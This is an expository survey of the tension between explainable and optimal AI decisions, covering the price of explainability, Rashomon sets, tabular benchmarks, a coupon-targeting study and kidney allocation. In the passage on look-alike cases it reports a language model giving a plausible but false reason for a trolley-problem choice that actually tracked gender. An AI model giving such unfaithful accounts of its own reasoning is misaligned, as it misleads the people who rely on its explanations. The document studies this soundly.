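# Explainable versus optimal AI decisions: how pressure for simple explanations can lower decision quality

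## What explainable and optimal actions are, and the argument that they conflict

Explainability and optimality are two standards for judging an AI system's decisions. A decision is optimal if no available alternative has a higher expected value for the stated goal. It is explainable if a person can follow the reasons that actually produced it. Hospitals, lenders and courts that rely on AI generally want both, and researchers disagree about how often they have to choose between them.

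Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gave an early and fairly complete statement of the conflict in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. They warned that a demand for explanation might make a system reject a solution that cannot be captured in factors people understand. They added that the person in charge might discard such a solution for a worse one that is easier to defend. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued the opposing case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calling it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off.

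Part of the disagreement is about words. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and usage still varies. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses "interpretability" for how a model works internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) reserves "explainability" for the link between a model and existing scientific knowledge. This section therefore defines its terms before presenting the argument.

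### Actions, models and explanations

An action is something a decision-maker can do at a given moment, such as taking an umbrella on the way out. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as "take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10%". The optimal action is the one with the highest expected value for a stated goal, given what the decision-maker knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the slogan "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth −1 point and getting soaked is worth −10. At a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of −3, so taking it is optimal, even if the day turns out dry. Policies can be optimal in the same sense. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the branch of AI in which systems learn from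 rewards, defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

A black box is a model whose workings are too complex or too secret for a person to follow, such as the face recognition that unlocks a phone. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output, like the fairground rule that anyone above a certain height may ride. In the strictest sense Lipton considers, a person could work through every calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. By that standard, a model's size can matter more than its type, and a very deep decision tree (a branching series of questions) may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

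A post hoc explanation is a simplified account of a black box's output, produced afterwards and separate from the model. For example, an online shop may put "because you bought a tent" under a suggested camping stove, although the calculation may have drawn on thousands of other customers' purchases. A faithful explanation states what determined the decision. If a bank faithfully tells a refused applicant that the income was too low, the same application with a higher income should succeed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test faithfulness more generally by whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. If a model changes its diagnosis of heart disease between two patients who differ only in age, a faithful explanation has to mention age. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes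 faithfulness from plausibility, which is how persuasive an explanation is, and points out that an explanation can have either property without the other.

An action is explainable when someone can faithfully explain why it was chosen in a way the relevant person can follow. Whether an action is explainable depends on the person and on how long the rules allow the explanation to be, so the same action may be explainable to a cardiologist but not to the patient.

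### The price of explainability

Let A be the set of available actions, E the subset of explainable ones, and U(a) the expected value of action a. The price of explainability is the value of the best action minus the value of the best explainable action:

Price = max U(a) over all a in A − max U(a) over all a in E

For a fixed U, this number is never negative. Every action in E is also in A, so the best action in A is at least as good as the best action in E. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) prove a similar result for classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. They show that the lowest error rate achievable within the interpretable subset is never below the lowest achievable in the full set. The only fact about interpretability their proof uses is that it picks out a subset.

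Choosing only from E loses no value exactly when E contains an optimal action. This happens when the best action is easy to explain, or when at least one of several tied for best is. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) holds that this is common in prediction. For many problems, requiring the model to be a scoring system, with a few whole-number weights that a person can add up, does not change the optimal value.

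The result depends on using the same U to evaluate the explainable action and the optimal one. If patients stick to a treatment better when they understand it, U should include that benefit from the start, and the easily understood treatment may then be optimal. Anyone who counts the benefit only for the explainable treatment will seem to find that it is better than the optimal one, but they have judged the two by different goals.

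The phrase "price of explainability" comes from work on clustering, the task of sorting data points into groups. A clustering counts as explainable if a tree of threshold questions can produce it. *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems* (2021) defines the price as the unavoidable loss from that requirement. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) measures it as a worst-case ratio of costs instead of a difference. For k groups under one standard measure of cost, k-medians, the ratio is at most 1 + H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k−1). With five groups, the explainable clustering's cost is at most about 3.1 times that of the best clustering. This worst-case limit is a poor guide to typical results, though. Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2023) found in *A Framework for Data-driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* that the loss from requiring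 explainability can be very small.

### How the pressure to explain enters a decision

Justification pressure is any reward, rule or approval step that makes a decision-maker's success depend on how well it can explain its decisions. The simplest form is a ban on actions that nobody can explain. The decision-maker then picks the best action in E, the set of explainable actions, and loses the difference in value between that action and the best action overall.

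A reward for explainability is softer than a hard constraint. The system maximises U(a) − λL(a), where L(a) is the length of the explanation and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each unit of length. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) include both a penalty for poor interpretability and a hard constraint in one formula for training a model. The two forms are related but not interchangeable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) converts constraints into penalties of this kind, but notes that ensuring the model satisfies the constraints requires a different approach.

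An invented example shows how the reward works. A hospital's system chooses between two treatments, valuing each by the share of patients who recover. Treatment A has a value of 0.80 and needs one reason to explain it, while Treatment B has a value of 0.86 and needs five.

| Penalty per reason (λ) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.790 | 0.810 | B |
| 0.015 | 0.785 | 0.785 | Tie |
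| 0.020 | 0.780 | 0.760 | A |

At λ = 0.02 the system picks A and loses 0.06, or six recoveries per hundred patients. It switches to A once λ exceeds 0.015, the point where 0.80 − λ equals 0.86 − 5λ. Setting λ to 0.02 means judging that sparing the listener one reason is worth two recoveries per hundred patients. Hardly anyone would accept that trade if it were stated this way, but a designer who tunes λ until the explanations look tidy may never notice it.

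The loss from a reward has a ceiling. If the system picks A over B, B's advantage in value cannot exceed λ times the number of reasons saved, which here is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. A ban has no such ceiling, because a limit of three reasons would exclude B however many more patients it cured. The loss also depends on what else is available. If a hypothetical treatment C had value 0.855 and two reasons, the system would pick it at λ = 0.02, with a score of 0.815 and a loss of only 0.005.

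In the remaining form, a person must understand an action before approving it. Which actions count as explainable then depends on the approver's knowledge and time, and the system's designers may not know which actions qualify. Aigner and colleagues start from the problem that people may refuse provably optimal plans because the software that computed them seems to be a black box. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that errs in 2% of cases without explanation and a physician who errs in 15% but can explain every decision. They suggest that most of those involved would hesitate to trust the tool. Using the physician instead would mean 130 more errors per thousand patients. The case is hypothetical, and it assumes that the tool's error rate would stay at 2% in use, which is one of the things people ask for explanations in order to check.

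### The argument in four premises

The argument that pressure for simple explanations lowers the quality of decisions runs as follows.

1. The best action is sometimes harder to explain than a worse one.
2. Those who judge explanations favour simple ones.
3. A decision-maker judged on its explanations shifts towards actions that have simple ones.
4. The shift leaves the people concerned worse off.

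A single real case would make the opening premise true. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, examine a stronger claim, that for some real tasks any gain in a model's performance necessarily makes the model less explainable. They think it highly likely that some domains contain patterns too complex for simple models to learn. Quartz's *the case against understanding why ai makes decisions* reports a related argument by the researcher David Weinberger that simplifying AI systems until people can follow them would undermine the reason for using them, their complexity and nuance. Rudin, by contrast, reports finding no high-stakes application that required a complete black box in years of work on health care, criminal justice and energy. Researchers still disagree about how often simple models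 predict less accurately than complex ones, and by how much.

The direction of the pressure depends on which explanations people prefer. If reviewers preferred long, thorough explanations, pressure to win their approval would push a system towards complicated actions. Psychologists have tested people's preferences directly, and Crook and colleagues cite work in which people preferred explanations with a limited set of relevant causes.

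In the hospital example, the shift in behaviour follows from the arithmetic, but a real decision-maker could instead find a better explanation for the action it already prefers. If someone worked out how to explain treatment B faithfully in three reasons, its score at λ = 0.02 would rise to 0.80 and the system would choose it. So the premise is strongest when the problem itself is complex and better wording can't make the explanation simpler. Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought AI systems were less exposed than people in one respect, because social pressure does not alter the systems' decisions. That seems right for a system trained only to predict outcomes, but it does not hold for one trained on human approval, because the pressure is part of its objective. The same group also thought the engineering cost of explanation might push companies with fewer resources to use suboptimal models that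 are easy to explain. Legal duties to explain decisions, in lending for instance, would add to that pressure.

The first three premises yield a loss in U, but this doesn't establish that anyone is worse off, because U may omit things that people value, such as the chance to contest a refusal or catch a mistake. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would accept a slightly less accurate loan system if it let outsiders verify that the system does not discriminate, but they saw little point in making a toaster explain why the bread is ready. They warned of "a bias towards explainable but suboptimal outcomes" but still recommended holding AI systems to the standard of explanation that the law sets for people, while conceding that there was little data on how burdensome this would be. Lipton instead argues that anyone who gives up predictive power for transparency should check that the reason is more than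 an institution's bias against new methods, because transparent models may win doctors' trust in the short term but hold back better health care in the long term.

### Two cases that resemble the conflict

Pressure for simple explanations can also leave an action unchanged but produce a simple, false explanation of it. Lipton warns that explanations optimised to satisfy listeners may be plausible but misleading, and compares them to college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Mayne and colleagues found a clear example in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a version of the trolley problem, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. Across the 18 language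 models they tested, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observer models predicted the next answer wrongly. On average, though, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the observers' errors.

A false explanation harms the listener's understanding but doesn't lower the quality of the decision, because the action is the same. In principle, removing the demand for an explanation would show whether that demand had changed the action or only the account of it. A system under pressure to explain itself simply can change either one, and changing the account is often easier. Strict checks on faithfulness rule out false accounts, so more of the pressure falls on the action.

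The other look-alike is a simple rule that is itself the best choice. One reason this happens is overfitting, in which a flexible model learns accidents of its training data that do not recur in new cases. Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted set, and restricting the set cannot lower it. Estimation error is the additional error from having to pick a model on limited data, and a smaller set often reduces it. In an invented example, the best flexible model would err on 10% of patients, but training on only 200 records adds 8 points, for a total of 18%. The best short decision tree would err on 13%, and training adds 2 points, for a total of 15%. With 200,000 records, both additions shrink towards zero, and the flexible model has the lower error, at about 10% against 13%. A hospital with only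 200 records that chooses the tree therefore gives up no accuracy it could have achieved with the flexible model.

This defence of simplicity has limits. Crook and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often do not overfit, even with more adjustable parameters than training examples. Simple rules can also be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues describe rules made of three short lists of conditions, where a case qualifies if it meets every condition on at least one list. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can reliably learn these rules in that readable form, but an efficient method can learn them rewritten as one very long list. Insisting on the readable form can therefore reduce accuracy or require far more computation, even when a perfectly accurate readable rule exists.

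Simple rules may also be best because people have to carry them out. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. A comparison of the two rules should include the effect of these mistakes, and once it does, the short rule can be the optimal policy even if the long one is more accurate on error-free data.

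## Whether simple models predict less accurately

The argument's opening premise is that the best action is sometimes harder to explain than a worse one. This is easiest to test in prediction, where researchers can train a simple model and a complex one on the same records and count the mistakes each makes on new cases. They have done this for decades and still disagree about the result, partly because they define "simple" differently and partly because they test on different kinds of data.

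### Breiman's dilemma and the DARPA chart

In a 2001 paper, the statistician Leo Breiman described a conflict between accuracy and simplicity, which he called the Occam dilemma. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. He had invented the random forest, a black box that combines the votes of many such trees. The paper divided statistics into "two cultures." One assumed a formula, usually linear, for how nature had produced the data. Breiman preferred the other, which used whatever algorithm predicted best. Rudin revisits his paper in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025).

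A chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, spread the same idea much more widely. It places families of models on a graph of accuracy against explainability, with neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. David Gunning and David Aha used a version of it in their 2019 description of the agency's explainable-AI programme. The chart is a sketch and plots no measurements. Rudin's 2018 paper against black boxes reprinted it and labelled it fictional. The chart shows what the programme's managers believed, which is weak evidence about how models perform.

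Rudin replies that Breiman judged simplicity by the wrong models. He had in mind linear models and the trees produced by CART, an algorithm he published with colleagues in 1984. CART picks one question at a time and never checks whether a different tree of the same size would predict better. Computers can now search for the best small tree, often within minutes. Linear models are limited because they must change the predicted risk by the same amount for every extra year of age. A generalised additive model, which still fits on a sheet of paper, replaces that straight line with a curve for each input and adds up the results, so the predicted risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off.

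Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had already made much the same objection in a comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. He reported that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics had performed equally well on test data. None of the adjustments he added for overlapping groups of borrowers improved his scorecard, which slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that the Fair Isaac case was an exception, whereas Rudin considers it the norm. One company's data cannot settle which of them is right, and a network with 2,000 weights is tiny by present standards.

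### Why many good models should include a simple one

Breiman himself had noticed that, for many datasets, a large number of quite different models predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin's main argument is that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

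Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this precise. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the average error of model f on the training data. Let f* be the model in F with the lowest error, and choose a small margin θ (theta). Then:

Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set ÷ size of F

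Suppose the best of a million trees misclassifies 28% of loan applicants, and θ is one percentage point. If 20,000 of the trees misclassify at most 29%, those trees are the Rashomon set and the ratio is 2%.

The next step is to measure the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ (delta) of it, so that a ball of radius δ around any complex model contains at least one simple model. If the Rashomon set has room for four separate balls, it contains at least four simple models, each nearly as accurate as the best complex one. If the set is too small or thin to hold a single ball, the argument does not guarantee that it contains any simple models. The proof also requires a smooth measure of error, so that a small change in predictions cannot cause a large change in error.

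Semenova and colleagues consider an artificial case in which the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for their accuracy guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156. They acknowledge that nobody would choose simple models this way. Real simple models share a structure, and if that structure doesn't suit the problem, all of them may fall outside the Rashomon set.

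Measuring a Rashomon set is often impractical, so the same paper suggests running several standard algorithms as an indirect test. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large and searching for an interpretable model is worth the effort. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, applied this test to credit data from FICO, where the task is to predict from 23 columns of credit history whether a borrower will default. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, and the organisers thought that no model could be both accurate and interpretable on it.

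| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The additive risk model is interpretable and has the best figures in the table, but results varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so most of the differences could be due to chance. A decision tree with seven leaves and a simple additive model using 11 columns both reached an AUC of about 72%. Any accuracy lost by using an explainable model is too small to detect in these data. However, defaults are unusually hard to predict for this group of borrowers, and no model got far above 70%.

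### How noise in the outcomes favours simple models

Outcomes are noisy when identical inputs can lead to different results. Two borrowers may have the same credit file, but one defaults because a factory closes. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that such noise is one reason Rashomon ratios are often large.

If chance flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ (rho), a model whose error rate would have been e has an error rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. With ρ at 20%, a complex model that would have erred on 10% of cases errs on 26%, and a simple one that would have erred on 15% errs on 29%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so more models fall within a fixed margin θ of the best one. The gap is also harder to measure. On 200 test cases, the standard error of the complex model's error rate rises from about 2.1 points to 3.1, about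 as large as the gap.

Semenova and colleagues argue that noisy data leads analysts to use simpler models. Noise makes the error on any one sample more variable, so performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases. An analyst who tests on records held back from training notices this and restricts the models, for example to shallower trees. Within the restricted class, a larger fraction of models perform nearly as well as the best one. The researchers observed this increase on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. When they added noise to four real datasets, the usual method of choosing a tree's depth produced shallower trees.

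A high Rashomon ratio does not by itself show that simple models are accurate. The ratio compares each model with the best in its own class, so a class of uniformly mediocre models would also have a high ratio. The evidence that the simple models predict well comes from the analyst's test on held-back records, and the result of that test depends on how much data there is. In the bound that Semenova and colleagues use, the penalty from noise shrinks as the number of records grows. A bank with records of ten million loans could therefore detect faint patterns that a simple model leaves out.

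Simple models can also gain accuracy because people can correct them. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments led to data corrections that made the predictions more accurate. A benchmark that gives every algorithm the same cleaned data doesn't measure this advantage.

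### Where the argument does not apply

The argument from noise does not apply to tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where the correct label for a given image does not vary. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, which she classes as problems without noise.

These tasks also lack input columns that mean anything to a person. The brightness of a single pixel, unlike a column such as income, is useless in a short rule. Crook and colleagues believe that some patterns are too complex for simple models, and they base this on the history of these tasks. Researchers spent decades building features for images and text by hand, and networks that learn their own features then clearly outperformed the handmade ones, even though almost everyone can recognise a chair or follow a sentence.

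Columns in ordinary tables also vary in how well people understand them. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to rate how understandable the columns were in two datasets, one on customers leaving a phone company and the other on detecting smokers from medical measurements. They then built models from the five best-understood of the ten most useful columns and compared them with models built from the five most useful. Accuracy remained high. The study was a proof of concept, and its volunteers were not the people who would normally receive the explanations.

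The simple models must also be able to predict almost as accurately as the complex ones. In a classic counterexample, a table has eight yes-or-no columns, and the outcome is positive whenever the number of yeses is odd. No column is informative by itself, so a model that adds up one contribution per column cannot represent the rule, and a decision tree needs 256 leaves. Most black boxes have trouble learning it too. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on new prediction models for tables, included the problem in a set of tests, and only three models solved it. Yet the rule is easy to follow once stated, so a problem can have a short explanation that none of the usual interpretable models can express.

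Noise also matters when researchers test simple models by training them to imitate a black box. A typical black box always gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs are a noise-free target even if it learned from noisy outcomes. The imitator has to reproduce all of the black box's patterns, including those that arose by chance in its training data, while a model fitted to the real outcomes can ignore any pattern that doesn't improve prediction.

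For example, suppose a neural network and a short decision tree each predict correctly for 72 of 100 borrowers. Both are right about 64 borrowers and both are wrong about 20. They disagree on the other 16, and each is right about eight of those. The tree predicts default as accurately as the network, but as a copy of the network it is wrong 16% of the time. Adding branches would make it a better copy but not necessarily a better predictor. The FICO models also have similar accuracy but use the data differently. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled one column, an outside agency's risk estimate, the error of the boosted trees rose by 18% and that of the logistic regression by 2%. A curve showing that small trees copy a network badly therefore measures how much accuracy is lost in describing that network simply, but small trees can still predict real outcomes as accurately as the network does.

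### Benchmarks with the strongest models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of interpretable methods so far, covering 16 methods and 216 real datasets. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the ranking was fairly stable, led by symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), a modern kind of additive model. On the 79 yes-or-no tasks, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's properties did little to predict which would do best. A study that tests only one interpretable method may therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability. The comparison included no black boxes, so it cannot measure that loss.

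*TabArena*, a public leaderboard that now covers 51 datasets, includes both kinds of model. It uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, with a default random forest fixed at 1000 points. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on one of the competing models, a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win on 91% of datasets. In the original *TabArena* (2025) results, the best version of EBM scored 1292, LightGBM, a popular form of boosted trees, scored 1532, and the leading neural network scored 1569. By the Elo formula, LightGBM would beat EBM on about 80% of datasets. EBM with default settings scored 1202, so it would beat the default random forest on about three-quarters of datasets.

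Elo counts wins, so a model that is always slightly better gets a very high rating. *TabArena* also reports how far each model's error is from the lowest error on each dataset. On average, the lowest error was 14.4% below EBM's and 8.3% below LightGBM's. If EBM had an AUC of 0.80 on a yes-or-no task, gaps of this size would put LightGBM at about 0.81 and the best method at about 0.83. The interpretable model usually predicts less accurately on these datasets, by a modest amount.

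The gap has probably widened since then. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. They read the labelled rows of a new table and predict the remaining rows without further training. The *Seldon TFM family* report describes these models as leading *TabArena* by November 2026, ahead of carefully tuned boosted trees. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported an Elo rating of 1676 for their own model, which placed only 11th among 99 entries. An Elo rating depends on the other competitors, so subtracting EBM's 2025 rating from this one would be misleading. *TabTune* (2025) gives a more direct measure, with accuracy typically two to four percentage points higher than that of boosted trees.

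These results count against Rudin's statement in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". But the advantage is not universal. On eight medical datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN-3 scored higher than the boosted-tree program XGBoost on four and lower on four. Its largest lead was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it trailed by 0.027 and 0.033 on two intensive-care datasets. Outcomes in intensive care depend heavily on events that no table records, so by the argument from noise, complexity should add little accuracy on such data.

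*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) tries to make a tabular foundation model easier to inspect by replacing its final stage with a weighted average of known outcomes, in which past cases more similar to the new one count for more. A doctor could then see how much each earlier patient contributed to a prediction. On 55 datasets, the modified model performed about as well as existing foundation models. However, a large neural network still determines which patients count as similar, and nobody can follow how it does so, so the model remains a black box except for its final step. The result suggests that a model can give a partial but faithful explanation with almost no loss of accuracy.

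Benchmarks suggest that, for prediction in general, the most accurate model is often one that nobody can follow. For a particular table with noisy outcomes and meaningful columns, using an interpretable model lowers accuracy by anywhere from nothing measurable to a few percentage points, and it is easy to test how much. The value of those few points, in money or lives, depends on the decisions that follow from the predictions.

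### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

An organisation can also keep the black box and attach a post hoc explanation. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a model as a function f that assigns an output to every input, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. The complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g and f differ on at least one input.

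If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then f would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is impossible.

In this theorem, "simpler" refers to K(f), the length of the shortest possible description of what a model does. The model itself can be far larger. For example, a network with a million weights might have learned only to refuse every applicant with an income below 40,000, which a single line would explain perfectly. Rao proves more generally that a function of low complexity has an exact explanation of equally low complexity. But no general method can calculate K(f) for a real network, so developers usually cannot tell whether a short and exact explanation exists.

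The theorem also doesn't establish how much an explanation gets wrong, because a single input on which the explanation and the model differ is enough to satisfy it. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article on Rao's paper, gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans. A simple explanation might match the model on every scan a clinic sees and fail only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. That match is no longer assured if the patients or the equipment change.

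Rao goes further for functions with no pattern, whose yes-or-no outputs resemble coin tosses. His proof supports theGIVEN claim that any explanation less than about 18% as long as the full list of outputs must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. He states this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the list, which is too strong. An explanation could list 90% of the outputs and answer "no" for the rest, making it about a tenth shorter than the list and wrong on only about 5% of inputs. The supported result also applies only to functions with no pattern, and a model with no pattern would be useless for prediction.

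A short post hoc explanation of a truly complex black box must therefore misdescribe it somewhere, and better explanation methods won't remove the problem. This applies to explanations of the whole model. An explanation of a single decision, or of similar cases, can be much simpler and still accurate. The theorem also does not imply that interpretable models predict badly. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the two cannot differ. The theorem is about how closely an explanation matches a model, not how well either predicts real outcomes. For example, the short tree that disagreed with the network about 16 borrowers describes the network imperfectly but predicts default equally well.

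A newer result does connect explanation with accuracy. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that, apart from small terms:

prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct output, given the input

Prediction error here means the logarithm of perplexity, which is high when a model gives the correct output a low probability. When correct outputs are complex, a model must either predict them badly or have a long explanation. This applies to interpretable models too, because such a model is a completely faithful explanation of itself. The strength of the limit depends on the output. A yes-or-no answer takes about one bit to write down, so the inequality places almost no limit on a model that predicts loan defaults. An essay or an image can take many thousands of bits, and a system that produces those well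 may have no complete explanation short enough for a person to read.

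## How much is lost when decision rules must be simple

A less accurate prediction does not always lead to a worse decision. Suppose a model puts a customer's chance of using a coupon at 30% when it is really 40%. If sending the coupon is profitable at either figure, the error doesn't change the decision. To measure how much explainability lowers decision quality, researchers therefore have to compare the outcomes of two policies, such as profit or lives saved, as well as the accuracy of their predictions.

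### A mailing rule that fits in one sentence

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured how much a US retailer that sold mainly electronics would lose by using simple decision rules. Before December 2003 the retailer mailed a $10-off coupon to a random half of 176,961 households. Its records held about 150 facts about each household's past purchases, along with what the household spent that December.

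Because coupons went to randomly chosen households, Zhang could estimate the profit from any mailing rule without trying it out. One possible rule is to mail only to Chicago. About half the Chicago households got a coupon and about half the others did not, so the treatment of these households already matched the rule. Their spending shows what would have happened under it, and counting each of them twice makes up for the households whose treatment did not match. Zhang assumed a 45% profit margin and subtracted 37 cents in postage for each coupon.

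He required the rule to be a single sentence that a sales assistant could say aloud, with at most five conditions. The sentence had to be the entire policy, not a summary of a more complicated one. To build such sentences, he turned each column of data into yes-or-no clauses. Past November spending, for example, became "none", "low" or "high", with the median among those who had spent anything separating low from high. A rule joins clauses with "and", "or" or "one but not both", and can negate any of them. With k clauses to choose from, the number of possible rules with n clauses is:

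3ⁿ⁻¹ × (2k)ⁿ

Fifty columns with three possible clauses each give 150 clauses to choose from (k = 150) and 243 million three-clause rules. Zhang estimated that checking every three-clause rule on his own data would take over three weeks. He instead used a greedy search, which finds the best single clause, keeps it, and then repeatedly adds the connective and clause that raise profit most. This takes about a minute even for ten clauses. The search can miss the best rule, so the loss he measured may be larger than the loss caused by simplicity itself.

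The resulting three-clause rule was to mail a coupon to customers who either had bought at least two items at Christmas over the past two years and spent less than $200 in spring, or had spent only a little during the previous year's holiday promotion. On customers held back for testing, the rule earned $2.80 per customer. The best black box, a neural network trained to choose whom to mail, earned $3.03, so using the rule lost 23 cents per customer, or 7.5%. The rule still earned 38 cents, or 16%, more than mailing everyone, which earned $2.42.

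The loss is uncertain. Zhang found no statistically significant difference between the network and the sentence, which had standard errors of 24 and 27 cents respectively. He also chose the network from four black boxes because it earned the most on the test customers, so its measured earnings are probably too high. Two of the other three earned slightly less than the sentence.

The retailer would mail about 18% of its customers under either policy, but only about a third of those would be the same people. Very different policies can evidently earn similar profits, as the Rashomon argument suggests. Zhang attributes the small loss to how little customers differed in their response to the coupon. He expects black boxes to do better where responses vary more or the dataset is larger.

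Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, used short decision trees to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to public labour-market programmes. They too report that requiring the policy to be both interpretable and fair reduced expected employment relatively little, though they limit this conclusion to their setting.

### Why simplifying a black box afterwards costs more

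A firm that already has a black box might try to summarize it in a sentence. Zhang tested this by searching for the three-clause sentence that best matched the network's choices, weighting each disagreement by the money at stake. The matched sentence earned $2.59 per customer, 21 cents less than the one learned directly from the sales data. He says the matched sentence earned 53 cents less than the network, but the profits he reports differ by only 44 cents.

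As in prediction, a sentence that imitates the black box also copies the black box's mistakes. It may use one of its three clauses to do so, whereas a direct search keeps a clause only if it raises profit. An exhaustive direct search finds the most profitable sentence on the data it uses, so no copy can earn more on that data.

That guarantee does not extend to new customers. Zhang's test of the two methods was also somewhat uneven, because the copying method needs one set of customers to train the network and another to fit the sentence. Each step therefore had only half as much data as the direct search, which may account for some of the 21 cents.

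### Comparing the loss with a fine

Zhang also asked whether a firm would accept the loss to avoid a penalty. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires firms to explain automated decisions in the way he assumes. For a firm with ten million customers, a loss of 23 cents per customer comes to $2.3 million for one month's promotion. If a euro is worth a dollar, a 20-million-euro fine with a 10% chance of enforcement has an expected cost of $2 million. This is less than the loss, so a firm that considered only these two sums would keep the black box.

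This conclusion is fragile. The loss would equal the expected fine at 20 cents per customer, and the standard errors are much larger than the three-cent difference. The calculation also compares one month of profit with a fine that has no stated period. If the firm ran a promotion every month, Zhang's figures would put its loss at $27.6 million a year, far above the expected fine, but this assumes every month is like December. The calculation also leaves out any goodwill the firm might gain from customers who understand why they did or did not get a coupon.

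### From predictions to decisions about kidneys

In kidney allocation, a small loss of accuracy can lead to a larger loss in decision quality. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. Staff offer each kidney to patients in a ranked order, and some usable kidneys deteriorate before anyone accepts them. Staff can skip patients on the list to place a kidney faster, but this is unfair to those patients.

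In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether anyone in the first 100 places on the list would accept a given kidney. They used records from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, and set aside the records of 21,574 kidneys for testing.

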